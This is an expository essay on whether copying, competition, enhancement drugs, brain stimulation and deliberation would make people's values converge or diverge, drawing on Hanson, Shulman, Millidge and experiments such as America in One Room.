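In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that agents who share values can coordinate better, but doubts that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks on a large scale. Evolution has produced closely shared aims within a single brain, but much weaker shared aims within a species. Human organisations show the same pattern, with more loyalty in a team or firm than in a nation. Identical values also don't guarantee good coordination. Two rescuers who both want to save as many people as possible may still search the same building if they can't talk to each other.

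Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that anyone could easily install in every part of a large system. In a mind copied from a brain, values may be hard to separate from skills and habits. Copies that adapt to different jobs might then develop different values, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of work.

Frequent deletion would also reduce innovation. Copies that learn different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind, so a superorganism that always restarts from a single version has to choose a compromise. For example, suppose one emulation scores 7 at both law and engineering, while a specialist in either scores 9 at that job and 4 at the other. The generalist is the best single template, but a firm that employed both specialists would do better at both jobs. Shulman allows for saving a new version after a copy has learned something,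 but each new version is another mind whose values have to stay the same.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources, and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Such agreements would favour people who accept these terms peacefully, but would not require devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little extra. He concludes that organisations might become somewhat larger, but sees no reason to expect one to encompass a civilisation.

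The disagreement depends largely on how quickly copies' values would diverge and how much useful learning they would lose by restarting. Nobody has measured either, or tested whether an emulation would keep its original's values, whether inspectors could verify its loyalties, or whether it would accept deletion. Shulman cites studies showing that fatigue and boredom reduce people's output, which suggest that a rested copy would work better but not that it would be loyal. Hanson's comparisons with species and firms draw on real cases, but none of those species or firms could make an exact copy of its most loyal member, the ability that matters most in Shulman's argument.

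### A thousand clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. He calls all the copies of one human a clan. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason magazine, he imagines that each clan might have billions or even trillions of members. Once a thousand people have become emulations and a thousand useful mental tweaks are available, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and other essentials. He also thinks the economy might double every month.

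Like Shulman, Hanson expects emulations to accept that copies will end frequently. Most of those running at any one time would be "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. He expects an emulation to see this as a choice about whether to remember the task rather than whether to die. Using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from the work. Hanson does not think the members of a clan must share every aim to accept this, and he expects clans to work hard to keep their members from arguing or competing.

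Hanson expects the emulation population as a whole to value work, honour, order, hierarchy and religion more than people in rich countries do now, and to value leisure, travel and variety less, partly because the people copied would be exceptionally driven. He also believes that poverty pushed people in farming societies to conform and that wealth has since weakened this pressure, so a return to near-subsistence wages would restore it. He says that most emulations would be glad to be what they are. A population copied from people who love their jobs would be likely to feel that way, so its gladness would not show whether humanity would have chosen such a future.

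Clans can disagree with each other even if the members of each clan share the same values. Suppose someone picked 1,000 people at random and made a billion copies of each, and the copies' values did not drift. Two emulations drawn at random would come from different clans 999 times out of 1,000, and their values would then differ, on average, as much as those of two random humans do now. Copying by itself would therefore barely reduce disagreement in the population. Disagreement would fall if the originals already had similar values, as Hanson expects, or if some clans outgrew the rest. If one clan grew to 90 per cent of the population, two random emulations would both belong to it 81 per cent of the time.

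In the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Andy Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of his forecast being completely accurate below one in a thousand. The forecast assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, and progress since 2016 has made this much harder to believe. The argument about selection does not depend on this assumption, since it applies to any agents that can copy themselves.

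### Whether competition would remove what people value

According to Shulman, Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. Suppose most emulations spend 2 per cent of their time joking with friends, while a few have no sense of humour and work instead. The humourless ones get about 2 per cent more done. If they use the extra income to make more copies, they could grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in roughly 230 periods, without anyone deciding that humour was worthless. The survivors' values would be extreme in that productivity had displaced all the others.

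Shulman adds that competition could force emulations to adopt risky edits to their minds. If an edit raised output but sometimes caused insanity or a change in values, emulations that refused it might be unable to pay for their hardware. He also cites Hanson's 1998 suggestion that competing space colonists might evolve to spend nearly everything they had on colonising faster, leaving almost nothing for lives worth living.

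The jokes example assumes that humour contributes nothing to work. In a December 2025 keynote (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that many human values exist because they help people compete. Affection helps people exchange favours, curiosity leads to useful discoveries, and anger makes people punish cheats. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who do not, so he thinks AI systems under similar pressure might evolve values that humans would recognise.

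Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced the others. He explains this partly by frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common because others specialise in countering it. In the earlier calculation, the faster-growing group had the same 2 per cent advantage however large it became. If the advantage shrank steadily and vanished once the group reached 30 per cent of the population, its share would level off there. But this kind of variety could persist even among agents with identical values, because they can pursue the same goal by different methods.

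According to Millidge, cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, ways to gain from trade, and memories of how others have behaved. Their computing power must also be limited, because a rule such as "do not steal" saves people from calculating when theft would benefit them. An agent that could always do the calculation might cooperate just as often without valuing honesty.

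Copying could undermine the first of these conditions. Millidge observes that a pharaoh who sent out a general had to worry that the general would seize the throne, which helped to limit the size of empires. A mind that could send an exact copy of itself would have much less to fear. He suggests that such minds might merge or grow into "super-minds", in which a member that began reproducing for its own benefit would act like a cancer. These resemble Shulman's superorganisms, though Millidge expects a super-mind to need values that appeal to those who join it.

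Some readers of the talk were less hopeful. One pointed out that machines could show trust and affection toward each other without including humans, and compared this to a world of only corporations, which could make agreements and have reputations but would otherwise be dead. Another argued that competition would not lead to friendship and play when an AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself. Human history supports Millidge's claim that competition can produce kindness, but it is weaker evidence that competition would preserve kindness among minds that can copy themselves, because our ancestors had to cooperate with people who were not their copies.

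### Whether agreements could stop selection

Selection would stop if nobody could turn higher output into more copies. A law might set a quota for each clan, or a tax might cancel the 2 per cent advantage. Hanson thinks that strong global coordination could regulate copying but would need extensive surveillance, which is hard to manage. Shulman suggests that superorganisms could make this surveillance easier. Two distrustful countries could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. The teams would examine everyone for violations of the treaty, and any member could report one. Inspectors could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to a saved state, so neither country would have to fear that they would leak its secrets.

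Bostrom calls a single authority that could control such competition worldwide a "singleton". Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton more likely, which would reduce the danger from competition but increase the danger that the authority has bad values. A police force of identical, unchanging emulations could protect a liberal constitution or keep a totalitarian government in power forever.

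The timing of an agreement would also matter, because the agreement would preserve whatever mix of values existed when it took effect. If a treaty froze the population in the table at period 100, the faster-growing group would have 7 per cent of the members. At period 300 it would have 79 per cent, and might see no reason to sign. Shulman therefore suggests selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations for benevolence, so that any superorganisms and global authority that grew from them would stay closer to human values. This depends on being able to tell a benevolent emulation from one that behaves well only during testing.

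## Surveys and trials of changing the human mind

No emulations exist to test Shulman's or Hanson's predictions, but living people can say which parts of their minds they would change, and many have taken drugs or received implants that altered how they judge, trust or choose. Their answers give some idea of what people would change first if they had more power over their own minds. The medical evidence shows how changes to the brain can affect motives and beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it.

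### Which traits people would change

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies in which healthy young people considered taking drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. In one study, participants rated how fundamental each of 19 traits was to a person's identity and said whether they would enhance it. The more fundamental a trait seemed, the fewer people wanted to improve it. Participants rated empathy and kindness the most fundamental, and Carter (2015), in *Putting a Price on Empathy*, reports that only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness, the lowest shares in the study. Hanson's summary on Overcoming Bias, *Improved Cores Unwanted*, also lists self-confidence and self-control as unpopular enhancements, and rote memory, mathematical ability and wakefulness as popular ones.

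Some of this reluctance may depend on how a drug is described. Riis and colleagues found that people were more interested in a drug when an advertising slogan presented it as enabling the real self instead of enhancing it. The slogan also removed their preference for changing less fundamental traits. But the trait in that study was social comfort, or ease with new people. Carter points out that participants had rated it less fundamental than kindness and were already much more willing to enhance it, so the slogan might not work for kindness.

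People may also turn down more kindness because they think they have enough. The British Psychological Society describes a survey by the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin, in which 800 people in two groups gave honesty, compassion and fairness a low priority among the traits they wanted to improve. General contentment with themselves doesn't explain this, since 78 per cent of people in a 2016 study mentioned in the same article wanted more of at least one of the five broad personality traits that psychologists measure, such as extraversion or emotional stability.

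If only a tenth of a population made itself kinder, the effect on disagreement would depend on how kind those people already were. Suppose ten people have kindness scores of 1 to 10, one at each score, so that two chosen at random differ by 3.7 points on average. A drug that adds 3 points would lower that average difference to 3.2 if the person at 1 took it, but raise it to 4.3 if the person at 10 did. Average kindness would rise by 0.3 points in either case.

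The second case seems more likely if people judge the drug by their present values. Someone who cares little about others has little reason to want to care more, much as the realistic agent protects its goals. One reader who commented on Hanson's post claimed to be well below average in empathy and kindness, and had no desire to increase either. But that is only one reader, and none of these surveys reports whether the least kind participants were the least willing. Carter notes that advocates of moral enhancement have long worried that the people who most need it would be the last to volunteer.

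People's views of moral enhancement also depend on the method. Budić, Galjak and Rakić (2021), in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, define moral bioenhancement as the use of medical, pharmacological or biotechnological means to improve moral dispositions and motives. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old who bullies a classmate and then joins a programme to raise empathy. The programme was a daily pill for some participants and a video game for others, with the same intended effect on the child's empathy. The pill troubled people significantly more, and most opposed it, but people were open to the game. People who would never change their values with a drug may therefore accept an equally large change from something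 that looks like play or education.

### Those who refuse whatever the benefit

The largest recent survey covers appearance, health and cognition, but not moral traits. In October 2025, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, showed each of 5,556 Americans one imaginary technology, either a gene edit or an implant, that would improve the skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or memory and concentration. The researchers randomly varied whether it restored people to normal or took them beyond normal, and whether the side effects, which had a 1 per cent risk, were mild or severe.

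About 53 per cent said they would use the technology. Those who declined a health or cognitive technology could then name a benefit that would change their minds, up to ten extra years of healthy life or a doubled salary. They could also say that no benefit would, and about 28 per cent of everyone who saw those scenarios did so.

| Technology | Would use it | Would refuse at any benefit |
|---|---|---|
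| Improves health | 58% | 22% |
| Improves memory and concentration | 51% | 33% |
| Restores normal function | 55.5% | 22% |
| Takes people beyond normal | 49.6% | 32% |
| Risk of mild side effects | 54.9% | 26% |
| Risk of severe side effects | 49.6% | 29% |

Describing the same technology as an enhancement put people off about as much as the threat of neurological damage did, but it had a much larger effect on whether they would refuse it whatever the benefit. Immordino and colleagues conclude that a substantial minority treat the line between repair and enhancement as a principle and do not weigh it against benefits. The reasons people gave fit this conclusion. Among those who would refuse whatever the benefit, 48 per cent worried about playing God or crossing religious boundaries, compared with 28 per cent of those who would use the technology. In both groups, 22 per cent worried about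 inequality.

People with different values seem to want different changes, at least in that some want none. Respondents who cared more about sanctity were less supportive of such changes, particularly those that went beyond treatment. But only about 13 per cent of those who would refuse enhancement themselves favoured a ban, against 6 per cent of the whole sample. A society with these attitudes would allow enhancement and then divide into users and non-users, whose values would have differed from the start. Whether the two groups then moved further apart would depend on how enhancement changed the users' values, which the survey can't show.

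The figures also depend on where and how researchers ask. *A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies* (Nakazawa, Mori and colleagues, 2022) presented four scenarios to 1,258 people in Japan and found that only about 20 per cent were willing to use the technologies. The preference for repair over enhancement is more consistent. *Bottom Up Ethics*, which reviews earlier surveys, describes one in which people were more comfortable with drugs that bring someone up to the norm than with drugs that raise someone above it, across twelve cognitive, emotional and social abilities. In another, people preferred an enhancer that supports a user's effort to one that replaces it.

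PsyPost's *dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* reports a questionnaire study of 450 people by Elena Schönthaler of the University of Graz and her colleagues. People with what psychologists call dark traits, such as narcissism and callousness, were more interested in raising their mental abilities with future technology. If they acted on this interest, the first effect would be to make people with unusually self-centred values more capable, without changing anyone's values.

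All these people were answering questions about products that didn't exist. In the American survey, about 71 per cent had never heard of human enhancement technologies or knew little about them. Their views could change once neighbours and colleagues had tried one, and people who refused on principle when the salary was imaginary might accept if it were real. The surveys are better evidence of which enhancements people would seek first. If people want wakefulness, memory and health first and kindness last, early changes in values would mostly be side effects of drugs and devices used for other reasons.

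### Motives that change by accident

Some medicines already change what patients want. Dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine, ease the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease, but they also give some patients powerful urges to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex. A 2010 study of 3,090 patients by the neurologist Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found at least one such disorder in 17 per cent of those taking an agonist and 7 per cent of those not taking one. The study compared patients at one time and did not assign the drugs at random, so it could not show on its own that the drugs caused the disorders, but doctors often see the urges fade after they reduce the dose.

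A change like this widens the differences between people, because most patients still want what they wanted before, while a minority come to want one thing so strongly that it crowds out the rest. Patients also do not meaningfully consent to the change, since someone who agreed to treatment for a tremor did not agree to a new desire to gamble.

### Serotonin and the wish to avoid harm

Antidepressants that raise serotonin levels are among the most widely used drugs that act on the brain. Sandberg and Fabiano cite serotonin research as a reason to expect that drugs like those in their simulation will become available. In one experiment they mention, people with depleted serotonin were more likely to keep overharvesting a shared resource.

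In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave a small group of healthy volunteers a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram and, on another day, a placebo. On citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several when the harm was direct and personal, such as pushing someone in front of a train. They were also less likely to reject an unfair offer in a bargaining game, which would have punished their partner by leaving both players with nothing. The effect was stronger in people who scored high on empathy. If that holds generally, the drug would move everyone in the same direction but widen the gap between more and less empathic people.

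A larger experiment from the same group in 2015 measured how much money people would give up to avoid electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. In the citalopram part, which had 89 participants, people on placebo gave up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger. Those on citalopram gave up about 60p and 73p. The drug therefore made people more averse to harm in general but hardly changed how they weighed others against themselves, since they gave up about 1.2 times as much for the stranger with or without it. In a separate part with 86 participants, people on levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, gave up about 35p per shock for themselves and for the stranger, so they no longer showed extra concern for the stranger.

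These are averages, and a rise in the average can widen disagreement, narrow it or leave it unchanged. Suppose two people would pay 24p and 64p to spare a stranger, an average of 44p, and a drug raises the average to 73p. If it adds 29p to each amount, they are still 40p apart. If it raises both amounts by the same proportion, they pay about 40p and 106p, and the gap grows to 66p. If it affects only the less generous person, they might pay 82p and 64p, and the gap shrinks to 18p. Crockett's 2010 finding about empathy gives a hint of the second pattern, in which the gap grows. Most drug trials report only the average shift, which doesn't show how the gap changed.

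A single dose in a laboratory also differs from ordinary use, because patients take antidepressants for months or years and their brains adapt. And changing how people judge a story about a train, or how they trade pence for shocks, is different from changing what they want for its own sake.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin, a hormone with roles in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding, was for some years the leading candidate for a moral enhancer. Researchers give it to volunteers as a nasal spray. Its reputation began with *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), by Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues. In their experiment, an investor received 12 units of money and could send some to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger could choose how much to return. Of 29 men who had taken oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of 29 who had taken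 a placebo. The oxytocin group sent 17 per cent more on average.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating this. In 2015 Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough pooled the later attempts and found an average effect close to zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. But in those attempts, unlike in the original, the players had not briefly met before the game. Carolyn Declerck, Christophe Boone and colleagues, including Fehr, therefore tested 677 men, some of whom had met and some of whom had not, in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020). They fixed their methods and analysis in advance and had more than ten times as many participants as the original comparison. They found that oxytocin did not increase trust among men who had met, as the players in the 2005 experiment had.

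Declerck and colleagues searched the data afterwards and saw signs that oxytocin might raise trust in less trusting men, but only among those who had not met. This would be convergence, since the least trusting would move toward everyone else. Declerck and colleagues say the finding needs confirmation, and a pattern that appears in one subgroup under one condition, after the main test has failed, is often due to chance.

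### Oxytocin and favouritism

Carsten De Dreu and colleagues proposed that oxytocin makes people kinder to their own group and not to people in general. In three experiments published in *Science* in 2010, each with 49 to 77 men, they used a game played in small groups. A player could keep his money, pay it into a pool that helped his own group, or pay it into a second pool that helped his group just as much and also took money from a rival group. Men on oxytocin paid more into the first pool but no more into the second. In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu's team gave Dutch men dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save five. After oxytocin, the men were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with an Arab or German one.

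If these results are right, a drug like oxytocin would bring members of a group closer together but leave groups as far apart as before, or further apart. Fabiano (2018) builds on this possibility in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, arguing that a drug that greatly increased cooperation between individuals would probably reduce cooperation between groups. Such a drug might also make users more willing to modify themselves further, because it would change their motives, including their motive to continue. For example, early users who became more loyal to their own side might then choose a second drug to increase that loyalty.

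Critics dispute both what the experiments mean and whether the effects exist. Frances Chen, Robert Kumsta and Markus Heinrichs replied to the 2011 paper that more warmth toward one's own group need not reduce warmth toward others, and that there was little evidence of hostility to outsiders. De Dreu's own game supports them on this point, because men who could help their group without hurting anyone did so. But the earlier formula for group preferences showed that people whose concern grows only for fellow members may harm outsiders when that is the only way to help their own group.

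The statistical criticism is more damaging. Hasse Walum and colleagues calculated in 2016 that a typical nasal oxytocin study had less than a one in five chance of detecting an effect of the size suggested by pooled results. When studies are that small, positive results tend to exaggerate the effect, and many are false. A Belgian laboratory reviewed all its oxytocin studies, including unpublished ones, and found that the published results were mostly positive but the average effect across all the studies was about zero. The experiments on favouritism belong to the same literature as the trust experiment, used samples of similar size, and have not had a replication as large as Declerck's.

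A later study by Nina Marsh and colleagues (2017) compared people with different starting values. The researchers gave 183 Germans the chance to donate to poor people, half of them refugees and half natives. Participants with little hostility to foreigners already gave more to refugees, and oxytocin increased this. Those with more hostile attitudes did not give more to refugees after taking oxytocin alone, but when the researchers also told them how much their peers had given, their donations to refugees rose by 74 per cent. The doubts about small oxytocin studies apply here too, but if the result holds up, the social norm determined whether the drug moved the two groups further apart or closer together.

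### Psychedelics and beliefs about the world

Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, produce a few hours of intense and strange experience that many users rank among the most important of their lives. To find out whether they also change people's beliefs about reality, Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed 866 people who planned to take a psychedelic, many of them at a ceremony or retreat, and followed up afterwards (*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, 2021). On average, people moved away from materialism, the view that everything is physical, and toward panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. The shift lasted at least six months among those who stayed in the study.

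The shift was larger in people who were more impressionable beforehand, and seemed to work partly through emotional closeness to the others present. Both details suggest imitation. A group that takes a drug together at a spiritual retreat may come away with more similar beliefs because the drug makes its members more open to what the retreat already teaches. Their beliefs would also move further from those of friends who stayed at home.

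The volunteers had chosen to go and there was no placebo group, so expectation could explain much of the change. Timmermann and colleagues found a similar shift among patients in a 59-person depression trial that compared psilocybin with an antidepressant. This is better evidence, though patients can nearly always tell whether they have had a psychedelic. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues found weaker support when they followed several hundred people before and after a psychedelic experience. Participants became more likely to attribute minds to animals, plants and objects, but hardly any atheists became believers or vice versa.

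Beliefs about reality aren't terminal values, although someone who came to believe that trees have minds might start to care about them for their own sake. There is much less evidence about political values. In 2018, Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported that patients felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian views a week after psilocybin treatment for severe depression. The study compared only seven patients with seven untreated people, and by seven to twelve months the change in political views was no longer statistically significant. Recovering from a long, severe depression may also change how someone sees politics, whatever the treatment.

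In *Right-Wing Psychedelia* (2021), Brian Pace and Neşe Devenot collect cases of people on the far right who used psychedelics and kept or deepened their views. They argue that the drugs don't push everyone toward liberal politics, and suggest that psychedelics loosen beliefs without determining what replaces them. A few case studies are enough to establish the first point, though they can't show how common such outcomes are. If Pace and Devenot are right, two hostile groups that each took psychedelics among their own members would probably grow further apart.

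Mixed groups might do better. For *Relational Processes in Ayahuasca Groups of Palestinians and Israelis* (2021), Leor Roseman and colleagues interviewed 31 people about ceremonies in which members of both peoples drank the psychedelic brew ayahuasca together. Participants described moments when national identity seemed to disappear, and others when they felt the pain of the other side, sometimes through its music or prayers. This is one of the few psychedelic studies involving two groups in real conflict. But people who agree to drink ayahuasca with members of the other side are already unusual, and the researchers did not compare these groups with mixed groups that met without the drug.

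Psilocybin may change some people and not others. Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths (2011) gave high doses to 52 volunteers and measured openness, a trait that covers curiosity, imagination and tolerance of other views. The 30 who had a mystical experience became more open, and their openness was still above its starting level more than a year later. The others changed little. This left the volunteers less alike on average, unless the 30 had started out less open than the others. People who become more open may also seek out arguments and experiences that change their values again.

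### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into a small region of the brain. The treatment helps many people with Parkinson's disease, and doctors also use it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. It is the closest thing medicine has to a switch for part of the mind, because a doctor can adjust the current or turn it off.

In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a 59-year-old Dutch man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash after surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. His musical tastes had been ordinary and fairly fixed, but he now bought all of Cash's records and played nothing else. He lost interest when the battery ran down and regained it when the stimulation resumed. A taste in music is a small matter, but the stimulation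 changed something he wanted for its own sake.

Many ethicists have concluded that deep brain stimulation (DBS) can change a person's personality or identity. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen disputed this in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists mostly relied on one another and on a few case reports, and that very little first-hand research supported the claim. In reply, Jonathan Pugh and colleagues agreed that the field needs better studies, but thought the existing cases and interviews gave some reason to believe that personality can change. They also argued that a shortage of evidence for such changes does not show that they don't happen.

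The dispute is hard to settle because several things change at once. Parkinson's disease can itself alter personality. Doctors usually reduce a patient's dopamine drugs after the operation, which may remove the urge to gamble or leave the patient apathetic. And people who can suddenly walk and work again have new choices to make. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients before and after surgery. Nearly all could move better afterwards, but many had trouble in their marriages or no longer wanted to work, and some felt that they were not themselves. A husband who no longer needs a carer may want a different life from the one his wife has arranged around his illness. The couple could diverge in this way even if the electrodes had not changed his values, just as larger budgets can expose differences that were always there.

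Brain stimulation can also make it unclear whether a patient should decide about treatment with the stimulator on or off. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported in 2004 that stimulation restored a 62-year-old Parkinson's patient's movement but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. No setting gave him mobility without mania. With the stimulator off, he was clear-headed but confined to bed. His doctors judged him competent to decide only when it was off, so they turned it off and asked him. He chose to have it turned back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

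## Experiments on discussion, reasoning skill and power

People hope that enhancement would let them hear more arguments, judge them better and act on their conclusions. Researchers can test small versions of these changes without drugs or electrodes, by giving ordinary people a little more discussion, reasoning skill or power and measuring how their attitudes change. Most of these experiments measure attitudes to public policy, which can change without a change in terminal values.

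### Talking to people who already agree

In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked 140 French schoolboys to rate statements about President Charles de Gaulle and about Americans. Each boy rated the statements alone, discussed them in a small group until the group agreed on a rating, and then rated them alone again. Brauer et al. (1995) report that the boys began with positive attitudes to de Gaulle and negative attitudes to Americans, and that discussion strengthened both.

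Psychologists call this group polarization. Each group's average became more extreme, whereas it would have stayed near its starting point if the boys had only moved toward one another, as people do in bounded-confidence models. Groups shift further in the direction they already lean. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* gives the example of a father of two with no savings who hears about a share that will either triple or collapse. Most people would advise him to be careful, and they advise more caution after talking it over.

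Discussion can therefore push two groups apart. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high-school students by how racially prejudiced they were and had them discuss racial issues with others like themselves. The gap between the more and less prejudiced groups grew.

One explanation is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side. Suppose a person's attitude equals the number of arguments they know for a proposal minus the number they know against it. Three supporters each know two arguments in favour that the others haven't heard, and all three know the same argument against, so each has an attitude of +1. After they talk, each knows six arguments for and one against, so their attitude is +5. Three opponents in the mirror-image position would go from −1 to −5, and the gap between the groups would grow from 2 to 10. But if all six had talked together,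 everyone would know six arguments on each side and have an attitude of zero.

Another explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and don't want to seem less committed. If three people stand at 6, 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and anyone below the average moves up to it, the average keeps rising and the whole group gradually moves toward 8 without anyone learning a new argument.

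These explanations have different implications for enhanced minds. A person who already knew every argument would hear no new ones from like-minded friends, so pooling arguments couldn't make them more extreme. But they might still become more extreme if they wanted their views to be as strong as their friends' views.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a study of 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The researchers screened out people who did not fit their city's reputation. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and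 Hastie, 2010) reports that opinions within the groups also became more uniform.

This matches the row for groups closing ranks in the first section's table. The opinions people gave anonymously changed in the same way, so they weren't just performing for the others. But the study was small and had no mixed groups for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the discussion or the makeup of the groups was responsible.

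### America in One Room

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, a method that gathers a representative sample of the public, gives them balanced information and has them discuss it in mixed groups. The largest test on American party divisions, called "America in One Room", took place in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 526 registered voters attended and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 voters answered the same questions but stayed at home.

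The participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. For each of these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans had chosen the other. In each party, most of those who took a position were also on the same side as the party's extreme members.

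The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the change was significant compared with the control group, which hardly moved. One of these 20 was a trade agreement, on which the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended in favour. The table shows each party's average before and after for five of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
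|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

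The parties sometimes converged without meeting in the middle. On refugees, Republicans moved more than two points and crossed the midpoint, while Democrats moved further from it. The gap over savings bonds nearly halved because Democrats' support fell, and both parties ended up opposed. The parties' average distance from the midpoint on the bonds rose from 2.07 points before the weekend to 2.57 after it, so they became more extreme as they converged. On the Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

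The people who had started at 0 or 10 moved furthest. Republicans who had given the trade agreement a 0, for example, gave it an average of 5.05 afterwards. Someone at the end of a scale can only move inward, so a few careless answers could produce some apparent moderation, but the deliberators who started at the extremes moved significantly more than their counterparts in the control group on all 26 proposals. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, a later article in Persuasion by members of the team, claims success on all 26 for the participants as a whole, but the original results support that figure only for those who began at the extremes.

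Members of each party also came to dislike the other less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth toward Republicans rose from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Among the ten Republicans with the most extreme opinions, it rose from 5 to 29.

### What lasted

Most of these changes faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell back to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the lasting change in attitudes was close to zero, and hostility between the parties had largely returned.

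The participants seemed to vote differently from the control group. In October 2020, a year after the event, 59.5 per cent of them planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of about 28 points, compared with about 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing, and by the following summer knew more about who controlled Congress.

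Part of the voting gap probably existed from the start. The participants were better educated than the control group, about a third of a point more liberal on the policy score, and less likely to be Republican. To adjust for this, the researchers used the control group to predict how people with a given background and opinions would vote. The prediction worked well for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started slightly left of centre. It also could not account for anything the survey didn't measure, such as what made some people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas discussing politics.

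If the attitudes faded because people went home to their usual friends and news, the change had depended mostly on the weekend's surroundings. People who could edit their own minds might make such a change permanent. The participants in Dallas couldn't do that, nor could they choose beforehand which of their opinions the weekend would change.

### Why Dallas and Colorado came out differently

The Dallas event differed from the Colorado groups in several ways at once. The organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, so most groups included people from both parties. A committee whose members held opposing views had checked the briefing papers, which gave arguments for and against every proposal. Moderators kept their own opinions to themselves and made sure the groups covered both sides. Participants could also question experts who disagreed with each other.

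All of this should widen the range of arguments people hear. The organisers also tried to reduce social pressure. The Dallas groups never voted, and participants gave their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, whereas the Colorado groups had tried to agree on a joint position.

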